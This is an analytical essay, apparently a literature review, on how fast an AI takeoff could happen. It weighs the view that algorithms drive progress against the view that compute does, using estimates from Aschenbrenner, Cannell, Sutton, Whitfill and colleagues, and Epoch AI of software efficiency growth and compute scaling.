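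Aschenbrenner expects a million times the research effort to speed up progress only tenfold, and he calls that estimate conservative. It implies that a 1% increase in effort raises the pace of progress by only about 0.17% on average, so he has allowed for severe diminishing returns. He also thinks the research is easier to automate than it sounds, because some of the field's biggest advances were simple tricks or fixes to mistakes, such as the correction of Kaplan's scaling laws.

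He considers compute for experiments the most serious bottleneck, since automated researchers would have no more chips than human researchers have. But he argues that they would use the same chips far better. They could check code carefully before running it, which he thinks would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. They could learn from every earlier experiment and predict many results without running new ones, as senior researchers already do. They could also test more ideas at small scale. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a sceptic who answers that such savings run out, while new ideas keep getting harder to find and require more experiments.

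Aschenbrenner himself reports a good objection from a friend, James Bradbury: tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories. One possible explanation is that most academics have few chips, which would suggest that labour without compute doesn't achieve much.

Aschenbrenner thought early automated researchers might appear in 2026 or 2027, with full automation and the tenfold acceleration by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. According to the METR study, progress at Anthropic had sped up about 1.9-fold by October 2026, mostly because of AI. His forecast was about algorithms alone, so comparing the two requires removing the contribution of compute. If compute supplied 58% of the earlier pace, as in the worked example in the first section, and kept growing as before, then software progress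 would have sped up about threefold. A tenfold acceleration of software would raise the overall pace about 4.8-fold. The forecast looks right about the direction and roughly right about the timing so far, but the speedup is still far smaller than he predicted for 2028.

Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress in a year would amount to only five years of AI progress overall. That conversion comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which counts six years of software progress as three years of overall progress because compute supplies the rest. The paper also concludes that progress averaged over a year won't be thirty times as fast as now without a major change in the kind of AI.

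### Whether a few large insights remain

Hanson doubts that any small group could find the few insights that would set off such a leap. His example in Hanson and Yudkowsky is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. But the team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argues that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community.

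Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's work was not recursive enough. A computer mouse may make an engineer's work easier, but it doesn't improve the engineer's brain, on which most of the team's performance depended. An AI that redesigned its own thinking would improve the part that matters most. The distinction is fair, but we can't infer from it how many insights the redesign would take.

Developments since the debate have supported Hanson on this point. He had written in the debate that AI succeeds when falling hardware costs let people apply old methods "more vigorously". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges Yudkowsky "quite wrong" about the relative importance of compute. It dates the current AI boom from 2012, when AlexNet succeeded largely because its developers ran a neural network on graphics chips, which let them make it much bigger. Over the next eight years, the compute used for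 the largest training runs doubled about every six months, and performance nearly always improved as compute grew.

Hanson was wrong about Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand as millions of logical statements. He thought well of it, while Yudkowsky correctly dismissed it. The review also can't show what would happen once AI does the research, because no AI was doing it in the period the review covers.

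Hanson's objection also weakens some versions of the view more than others. If progress needs thousands of small insights, a brilliant program in a basement is unlikely to get far ahead, and Byrnes's 30 person-years look far too few. Byrnes answers that hard problems can have simple solutions, and that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. The objection has little force against Aschenbrenner's version, since a hundred million automated researchers would be well suited to finding small improvements.

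### Whether the brain is already near the limit

Cannell agrees that a sudden takeoff would have to come mostly from software, but argues that software can't improve enough to cause one. In his account, new hardware gives software room to improve, and engineers soon use up most of it. Each new generation of video-game hardware allowed better games, for example, and programmers learned to exploit it fully within a few years. No programmer, however clever, could make a modern game engine run on an Atari console.

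He makes a similar claim about the brain. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution has tried many circuits for intelligence and reached similar solutions in separate lineages. AI researchers have rediscovered those solutions as neural networks. He concludes that there is probably no design thousands of times more efficient left to find.

Much of his argument with Yudkowsky concerns energy. Yudkowsky had written that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 operations a second at the synapses (the connections between neurons) on 10 watts. Reducing the energy by a factor of a million would leave less per operation than any conventional computer needs to work reliably. This is a strong reply about hardware, but it leaves open whether a better algorithm could do the same thinking in fewer operations.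 On that question, Cannell has only the argument from evolution.

Cannell and Byrnes both start from the brain but reach very different estimates of the computation needed to train an AI to match it. Cannell multiplies the brain's operations by about 32 years of learning, adjusts for the way graphics chips handle memory, and arrives at 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly 1,700 to 170,000 times the 6 × 10^20 FLOP implied by Byrnes's guess. Tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI if Byrnes is right, but only organisations with large data centres could if Cannell is. They disagree about how much of the activity of the brain's synapses an AI would have to reproduce, so counting synapses can't settle the question.

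Cannell also uses his estimate to set a limit on how fast an AI could improve itself. He assumes that each step up in ability takes about ten times as much training compute. When he wrote, soon after GPT-4, the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. From the top of his range, the next step would have taken all of those chips about ten days. But Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.3-fold annual growth in the stock of chips. Three years at that rate would cut the ten days to about seven hours, or to about three days for an AI that could rent only a tenth of the chips. Scale has therefore loosened the limit, which still makes a takeoff within hours implausible but does little to rule out one within a year.

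Two comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* respond to Cannell's argument. The first objects that the argument would also seem to rule out the gap between chimpanzees and humans, since chimpanzee brains went through the same long process of optimisation. The second grants that hardware will eventually stop progress but expects software to improve 10-fold to 1,000-fold first, with about 100-fold coming in 6 to 12 months. At 3-fold a year, a 100-fold gain would normally take a little over four years. Making that gain in 6 to 12 months would still be a fast takeoff, though slower than the takeoff of a few days or hours that Cannell set out to refute.

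Recent experience also makes it doubtful that software improvements quickly reach the limit of what the hardware allows. Researchers were still finding large efficiencies years after OpenAI trained GPT-2, as the 700-fold saving reported by Cunningham and colleagues shows. Cannell could answer that researchers needed newer and larger computers to find those efficiencies.

### Which claim about scale the case supports

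The short-run claim has the most support, because if a takeoff lasted only months, new hardware would arrive too slowly to change its speed much. But none of the arguments based on the brain shows that a takeoff would be that short.

There is little support for this view's claim about how much of AI's past progress came from algorithms. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that most of the story in AI had always been about software, but he didn't measure software's share, and the following decade makes his statement look doubtful.

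The frozen-compute claim would be true almost by definition for an AI that could learn everything it needed on one gaming GPU, but nobody has built one or shown how to. For the present kind of AI, the claim rests on two unproved assumptions: that large efficiency gains are still available on today's chips, and that automated researchers could find them without many more experiments. Aschenbrenner supports the second with plausible examples and with conversations in which colleagues at AI labs agreed that more careful work would save a lot of compute.

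## The view that compute sets the speed and algorithms follow

People who think compute sets the pace doubt that automated researchers could keep finding better algorithms without more chips. They think researchers find better methods largely because growing compute lets them test more ideas. If so, the supply of compute would closely limit how fast capabilities could rise in a takeoff.

### The bitter lesson

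Sutton (2019) concludes in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation proved far more effective than methods built on human insight. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat the available compute as fixed can improve a program mainly by adding their own knowledge of the subject. This helps at first, but over a slightly longer time than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available and a simpler method overtakes theirs.

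His main examples are games. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to give programs a human understanding of the game, and they dismissed the winner as brute force. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search, but their work proved useless once others combined search at scale with learning from games the program played against itself. Sutton finds the same pattern in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs containing knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract.

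Algorithms still matter in Sutton's argument. He recommends search and learning, which are themselves algorithms, because they keep improving as compute grows. His history compares general methods with hand-coded knowledge, but not more compute with a better general method, which is what automated researchers would be looking for. It also covers decades, so it provides little evidence about a takeoff lasting months.

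*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), adds that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, even with more compute. The breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently, for instance by estimating how good a position is without playing it out to the end.

### A model in which compute produces better algorithms

Sutton does not say where better general methods come from. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that these methods come from experiments, and that compute limits how many experiments a company can run.

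They measure capability by METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's compute for research and development also grew exponentially. The model connects the two trends in five steps:

1. The time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute: Y = F(A × C), where C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and F can be any smooth function.
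2. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experimental compute, E: dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.
3. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this settles at a constant rate, (λ/β) × the growth rate of E. If experimental compute stops growing, the growth rate of algorithms declines towards zero.
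4. Suppose 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by ε percent. The growth rate of Y is then ε × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A).
5. If the company always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate, g. The growth rate of Y is then ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Since the time horizon and compute both grew steadily, Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

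They estimate ε at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, the time horizon's growth rate is about 0.89 times that of compute. If compute grows 4-fold a year, the time horizon doubles about every 7 months, which matches the past trend. If compute grows only 2-fold a year, it doubles about every 14 months.

In this example, better algorithms account for almost half of the growth in the time horizon, but all of the growth depends on compute. So supporters of the compute-first view can accept that algorithms contributed half or more of past progress and still deny that progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

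### How well the evidence supports the model

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used essentially the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Under the model, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results, or 95% after correcting for models trained with an inefficient balance of parameters and data.

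The test supports step 4 but has no bearing on step 2, the claim that experimental compute produces algorithmic progress. It also covers only two families, and the researchers estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The gains level off somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive.

The historical trends can't establish step 2 either, because anything that grew exponentially would fit a steady rise in the time horizon about as well as compute does. Staff numbers, for example, also grew over the period, by about 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI.

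The rise has also become less steady. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, a figure that was later modestly corrected. With the values above, compute would have had to grow about 25-fold a year to produce that doubling time. Anthropic's recent acceleration raises a similar problem, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The simple proportional rule no longer fits well, though a defender of the model could reply that compute for experiments may have grown faster, or that the benefit of each experiment temporarily increased.

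Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation of their model, which is that leaving research labour out of step 2 rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. The model therefore can't be evidence that one won't happen. They describe it as accurate only while compute is the real bottleneck, or until such an explosion begins.

In an appendix they add human researchers, giving labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and compute one-third. This hardly changes the forecast, because staff numbers grow slowly. Halving compute growth now cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI could make the research workforce grow much faster. If the workforce grew 10-fold a year, then under the same formula algorithms would eventually improve about 4.3-fold a year even with no growth in compute. The dispute therefore depends on whether labour can substitute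 for experiments this easily, which a later section discusses.

### What a slowdown in compute would cost

To see what a slowdown in compute growth would do, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

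If the old trend had continued, AI would be able to complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that point in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Milestones that would have come later are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

The delays get longer still if each increase in compute brings a smaller proportional gain, as the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen results might suggest. AI that can do week-long tasks with a 50% success rate then arrives seven years late instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues present this scenario mainly as an illustration. The exact dates depend on a trend that has since sped up, but the result shows how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay a compute-first forecast, while an algorithms-first forecast might barely change.

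### Scaling beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues consider whether scaling could take AI from roughly the level of a median person to superintelligence, which they define as outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything. As a rough guide, they suggest a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

One estimate is that effective compute grows about 10-fold a year. Each year, chips' compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. Their product is 11.25, rounded down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow 10-billion-fold in ten years.

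Without algorithmic progress, hardware and investment would still multiply compute by about 550,000 over ten years. That is enough to change what AI can do even if no individual system becomes more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than today's, and think it would be hard to deny that this amounted to superintelligence. They suggest that whether scaling can continue for long enough is a bigger question than whether it would suffice.

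They write, however, that simply training bigger models on more text would not be enough even for human-level AI. High-quality text may run out later this decade, although AI systems may be able to generate useful data themselves. Moving numbers between chips could also take so long that much of the additional computing power sits idle. Scaling is one of four routes they describe, alongside new kinds of algorithm, groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves itself. It is the only one of the four that forecasters can extrapolate from past data.

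### How quickly compute can grow

Even if scaling could eventually produce superintelligence, it might be too slow to matter in a takeoff lasting months. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4- to 6-fold.

The total compute available to a company has grown at a similar pace. OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, by about 17-fold over the two years according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

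The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI also reports that the record for the most compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The right-hand column below shows how much each would grow at these rates during a three-month takeoff.

| | Growth per year | Growth in three months |
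|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 50% |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4× | about 40% |
| Largest single data centre | about 3.3× | 35% |
| World stock of AI compute | about 3× | 32% |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | 14% |

A sudden surge in chip production would make little difference. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, at about 6-fold. Even that rate would add only 57% in three months.

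Investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that five of the largest investors were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses generated in cash. It also estimates that AI uses tens of gigawatts of power worldwide, comparable to New York state.

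Larger projects also take longer, according to Epoch AI's 2025 estimates. A company can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, while buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $10–30 billion one, which may need a new power plant, takes two to three. A project of around $300 billion would require manufacturers to build new chip factories, which takes four to five years.

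Each 10-fold increase in compute adds about a year. Investors don't know what such large investments will earn, so they prefer to invest in stages and see the returns from each before continuing. Longer projects make them wait longer between stages. By this reasoning, OpenAI would get a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2035, not around 2030 as the trend implies.

The slowdown could be milder. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI accepts that political pressure or automated construction could shorten other projects. The slowdown also hasn't appeared in OpenAI's budget yet. Its compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year at the time of the analysis, and the company has since committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple the figure for 2025.

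Leading developers' compute can also grow faster than the world total for a while. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's AI compute, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with a combined 20% share and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if worldwide investment more than doubled every year.

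Both camps can use these figures. If researchers can keep improving algorithms on nearly fixed hardware, slow growth in chips means that software will determine the speed of a short takeoff. If they can't, slow growth in chips makes a short takeoff unlikely.

### How large a one-off jump could be

A company can do a much larger training run without waiting for new chips by taking existing chips away from other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between R&D and running models for users. Final training runs took about 10% of R&D compute in 2024, according to the estimate in the first section. If that share held in 2025, final training took about 5% of OpenAI's total compute.

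| Compute assigned to final training | Share of the company's total | Increase over usual |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 5% | 1× |
| Half of all research compute | 25% | 5× |
| All research compute | 50% | 10× |
| Everything, including compute for users | 100% | 20× |

We can check the last row against the number of chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and Epoch AI assumes in an example that training achieves about 30% of that. At that rate, running them all for 90 days would provide about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about eight times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest known training runs. So a company that stopped everything else could probably increase its training compute 8- to 20-fold.

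Companies can also use revenue to buy more compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The company then agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Its compute spending was set to double in one quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. If a company doubled its compute this way and diverted all of it to training, the 20-fold jump would become 40-fold, or about 2.3 years of normal growth in training compute. But companies can't all do this at once, since they would be bidding for the same chips. The hourly price of chip time had already risen by about 30% in 2026.

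A 10-fold jump in training compute equals roughly a year of recent progress by the ECI slope used earlier, and one company could fit that much scaling into a short takeoff. The short-run claim is therefore too strong if it means that training compute can't change much in a few months.

The company could do this only once, though. Diverting all research compute would stop the experiments that produce better algorithms, and cutting off customers would end the revenue that pays for the chips. A run with 20 times the compute would also need about 4.5 times as much training data if the company kept the usual balance between data and parameters. Some of the chips would be in different places or unsuited to training.

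During a takeoff, a company would also want chips to run automated researchers. Genewein and colleagues think it could run about 20 times as many within hours by giving them priority over other work. But the company would have to divide its chips among researchers, experiments and the final training run, so a jump in one would limit the others.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

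GPT-5 is hard to explain if training compute alone determines capability. It did better than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, on many useful tasks, including coding. Yet OpenAI probably trained it with less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern.

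Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a better investment. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The techniques behind the reasoning models of September 2024 made additional post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, though the estimate is rough and varies by benchmark. In its illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train would now cost $20 million to pretrain and the same $2 million to post-train, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

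OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments, data and time than the company could spare while Anthropic was ahead in coding. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could.

Other leading models followed the same pattern as GPT-5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. The models with the most training compute were often not the most capable.

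This counts heavily against the simplest compute-first view, in which the size of the final training run sets the pace. It counts less against the version in Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which compute for experiments also matters. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Experiments using that compute may have led to the discovery that made the smaller final run possible. But the spending figures don't show how much the discovery depended on the additional compute rather than on a good idea that researchers could have tested with less.

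Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary, because post-training would not stay a small part of the total for long. It therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. In this account, a better algorithm lets developers make rapid progress for a year or two without larger training runs, and then they need more compute again. A takeoff lasting only months could be over before they reach that point.

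## How much of past progress came from scale and how much from software

Researchers have no direct measure of software progress, so they infer it by subtraction. They record how much more capable models became over some period, calculate how much of that gain the growth in training compute should have produced, and attribute the rest to software. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, as a residual, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't account for.

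Suppose capability rises by k points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Then:

ln(software growth) = gain in capability / k − ln(growth in training compute)

If capability rises by 10 points in a year, k is 4 and training compute triples, the right-hand side is 2.5 − 1.1 = 1.4, so software efficiency has grown about 4-fold. If k is 5, it has grown only about 2.5-fold. Any mistake about k, or about how much compute developers used, therefore causes an error in the estimate of software progress.

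### The standard estimate

Forecasters often assume that software efficiency grows about 3-fold a year, a figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an earlier paper by two of them, applied the method to image classifiers and attributed roughly 45% of their progress to compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

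"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023, whose training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude. Researchers had tested all of them on predicting text from the same few collections, taken from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, so old and new models could be roughly compared. Other benchmarks rarely allow this over so long a period.

They then added time to the Chinchilla formula:

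L = A/N^α × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + B/D^β × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b describe how quickly the size term and the data term shrink each year for models with the same number of parameters and training tokens. The formula leaves out E, the loss of a perfect predictor, because the data was too noisy to estimate it, though including E barely changed the results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by checking how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The version they chose explained about 91% of the variation.

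Their estimates were 0.068 for α, 0.004 for a, 0.040 for β and 0.036 for b. A year of progress therefore reduced the data term as much as multiplying the training data by e^(0.036/0.040), or about 2.5. It reduced the size term only as much as multiplying the parameters by e^(0.004/0.068), or about 1.06. Since training compute is proportional to parameters times data, software efficiency grew about 2.5 × 1.06 = 2.6-fold a year. After refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data, they found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which means efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 6.3.

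Almost all of this gain comes through the data term, but that doesn't show that better data caused it. Neither a nor b is statistically significant by itself, and only the combined rate is reasonably stable. Better training text also has the same effect in the formula as algorithms that learn more from the same text.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that between 2014 and 2023, better software improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 58% of that growth, which they describe as slightly under two-thirds.

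Nobody observed a 22,000-fold saving directly, because nobody in 2014 trained a model with 2023 levels of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and Fogelson (2025) could account for less than 100-fold in small training runs. The next section discusses this discrepancy.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also calculated how much each change between pairs of models (more parameters, more data, better use of either) reduced the predicted error. They averaged over every order in which the changes could have happened. On this measure, scale accounted for 60–95% of the improvement. Its share was 81% between a 2012 model and GPT-3, and 93% between a 2018 model and GPT-3. The second pair covers only three years of software progress, during which developers scaled up very quickly.

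Both calculations are evidence against the claim about shares of past progress, at least for pretraining up to 2023. They don't cover post-training, which has since become much more important.

### How laboratories' choices bias the estimate

The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good software in a given year. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories differ and decide how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. Compute and software quality are then likely to be correlated within each year, and the formula attributes the effect of both to compute.

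For example, suppose software really improves 3-fold a year while training compute grows 4.5-fold, and a laboratory with ten times the compute of its rivals also has software twice as good. Its models perform as if it had 20 times the compute, so compute looks more powerful than it is. Growth in compute then seems to explain most of the following year's improvement, and the estimated improvement in software is 1.6-fold instead of 3-fold.

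| Software at laboratories with ten times the compute | True software growth per year | Estimated software growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as good | 3× | 1.6× |
| Equally good | 3× | 3× |
| Half as good | 3× | 9.2× |

The standard estimate is too low if the laboratories with the most compute also have the best software, and too high if laboratories with better software use less compute. Either pattern is plausible, because a good algorithm makes a larger training run more worthwhile, but it also lets a poorer laboratory compete with a smaller run by reducing the compute needed to reach the same performance.

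In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a co-author of the standard estimate, writes that because of this bias, software efficiency may have grown as much as nine times more slowly than his paper found. He calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". If the factor of nine applies to the exponential growth rate, software efficiency grew only about 12% a year, and compute supplied more than 90% of the growth in effective compute.

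### Later estimates

One way to reduce this bias is to estimate the effect of compute only from models that share the same software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) did this for three families of Meta's Llama models, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, applied to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Within each family, Meta used the same algorithms and data but different amounts of compute.

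Capability rose by an average of 0.168 on their scale for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. After they subtracted the contribution of compute, the best models still improved by 0.297 a year. Software efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

This approach avoids a doubtful assumption but relies on only 12 models from three families. Taken alone, the Llama 2 family gives an estimate of 4-fold a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

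They also tried several other methods, and other researchers have made their own estimates. Anson Ho compiles many of them in an essay for Epoch AI, including one by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

| Estimate | Method | Software growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Scaling law with a time trend, pretraining only | about 3× | 1.8–6.3×, or 1.5–64× with updated data |
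| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model, mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Effect of compute taken from three model families | 6× | 1–50× |
| The same, all models pooled | Effect of compute taken from every model with known compute | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| The same, regression | Capability fitted to compute and release date together | 20× | 7–40× |
| The same, direct observation | Falling compute needed for a fixed capability | 10× | 2–400× |
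| Scher (MIRI) | Falling compute needed for a fixed capability | 16× or about 60×, depending on the average used | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, February 2026 | Overall judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

Most of the ranges are 95% confidence intervals, but those for Scher's best guess and Anson Ho's judgement are 80% intervals, and the direct-observation range shows the spread of separate results. The estimates share much of their data and many of their assumptions, so they aren't eight independent measurements. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says his figure might change from one day to the next.

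He still thinks software growth of several-fold a year is likely, partly because of a comparison that needs no elaborate statistical model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did substantially better on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. That suggests software growth of about 2- to 5-fold a year, although the estimate depends on a single benchmark that developers have had years to prepare for.

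### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher's high figures measure how quickly developers can catch up with something that another developer has already achieved, which is not the rate that matters most for a takeoff. He starts with the first model to reach some level of capability, finds each later model that reached the same level with less training compute than any before it, and takes the slope of a line fitted through them.

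A developer who is catching up has several advantages. Its researchers know that the goal is possible, and they may know roughly how the leader got there. They may also be able to train their model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. Anson Ho's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. Measured by the compute needed to catch up, that is a 33-fold gain in efficiency.

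Distillation helps the leading company much less. If its best model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation can produce a model of similar ability with less compute. But training with another 10^25 FLOP won't use distillation to get a much better model, because there is no stronger model to learn from. Automated researchers at the leading company would have the same problem. A catch-up rate of 16- or 60-fold is therefore a poor estimate of how fast software advances the frontier, though it may help forecasters predict how soon other companies would follow.

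The two rates can also differ in the other direction. An innovation that works only in the largest training runs would advance the frontier without reducing the compute needed to reach older capabilities.

Catch-up rates are easier to calculate than frontier rates, but individual results can be absurdly high. One of the capability levels in Scher's analysis implies a 30,000-fold saving in compute a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year. More likely, OpenAI already had better software than xAI, which is the difference between laboratories that Whitfill warned about.

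### Three similar numbers with different meanings

Steven Byrnes, who expects a new kind of AI to drive a takeoff, thinks even the close agreement around 3-fold a year is misleading. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he compares three well-known claims:

- Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months.
- A guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithms improve about 4-fold a year, which means a halving every six months.
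- An estimate that the cost of running a model of given quality falls about 3-fold a year because of better algorithms, which means a halving every seven and a half months.

Byrnes argues that the first figure mostly reflects the switch to the transformer architecture used in today's language models and the Chinchilla correction to the balance of parameters and data. On this account, both changes grew more valuable as developers scaled up, so measured efficiency could keep rising for years after researchers stopped inventing anything.

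He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some hardware growth as algorithmic progress. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. It buys more chips, and connecting them all lowers that share to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60%. This makes the chips 1.5 times as useful, but anyone who already counted the new chips at 60% will count that gain twice.

Byrnes attributes most of the third figure, for inference, to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small models that developers distil from them. This makes an answer of a given quality cheaper to produce, but a company can't use that saving to train a better frontier model.

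Byrnes thinks core learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a reduction of about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests this could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisation for particular machines, and 8 from better data.

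Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or a little over 1.9-fold a year. Learning algorithms alone would have contributed only about 26% a year. But Byrnes chose the factors to show that his account could fit the total, and other combinations would fit equally well. He also says he wrote the piece quickly and has never trained a language model. His distinction between the three claims doesn't depend on his numbers and is more convincing than they are.

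### Why frontier models and small models give opposite results

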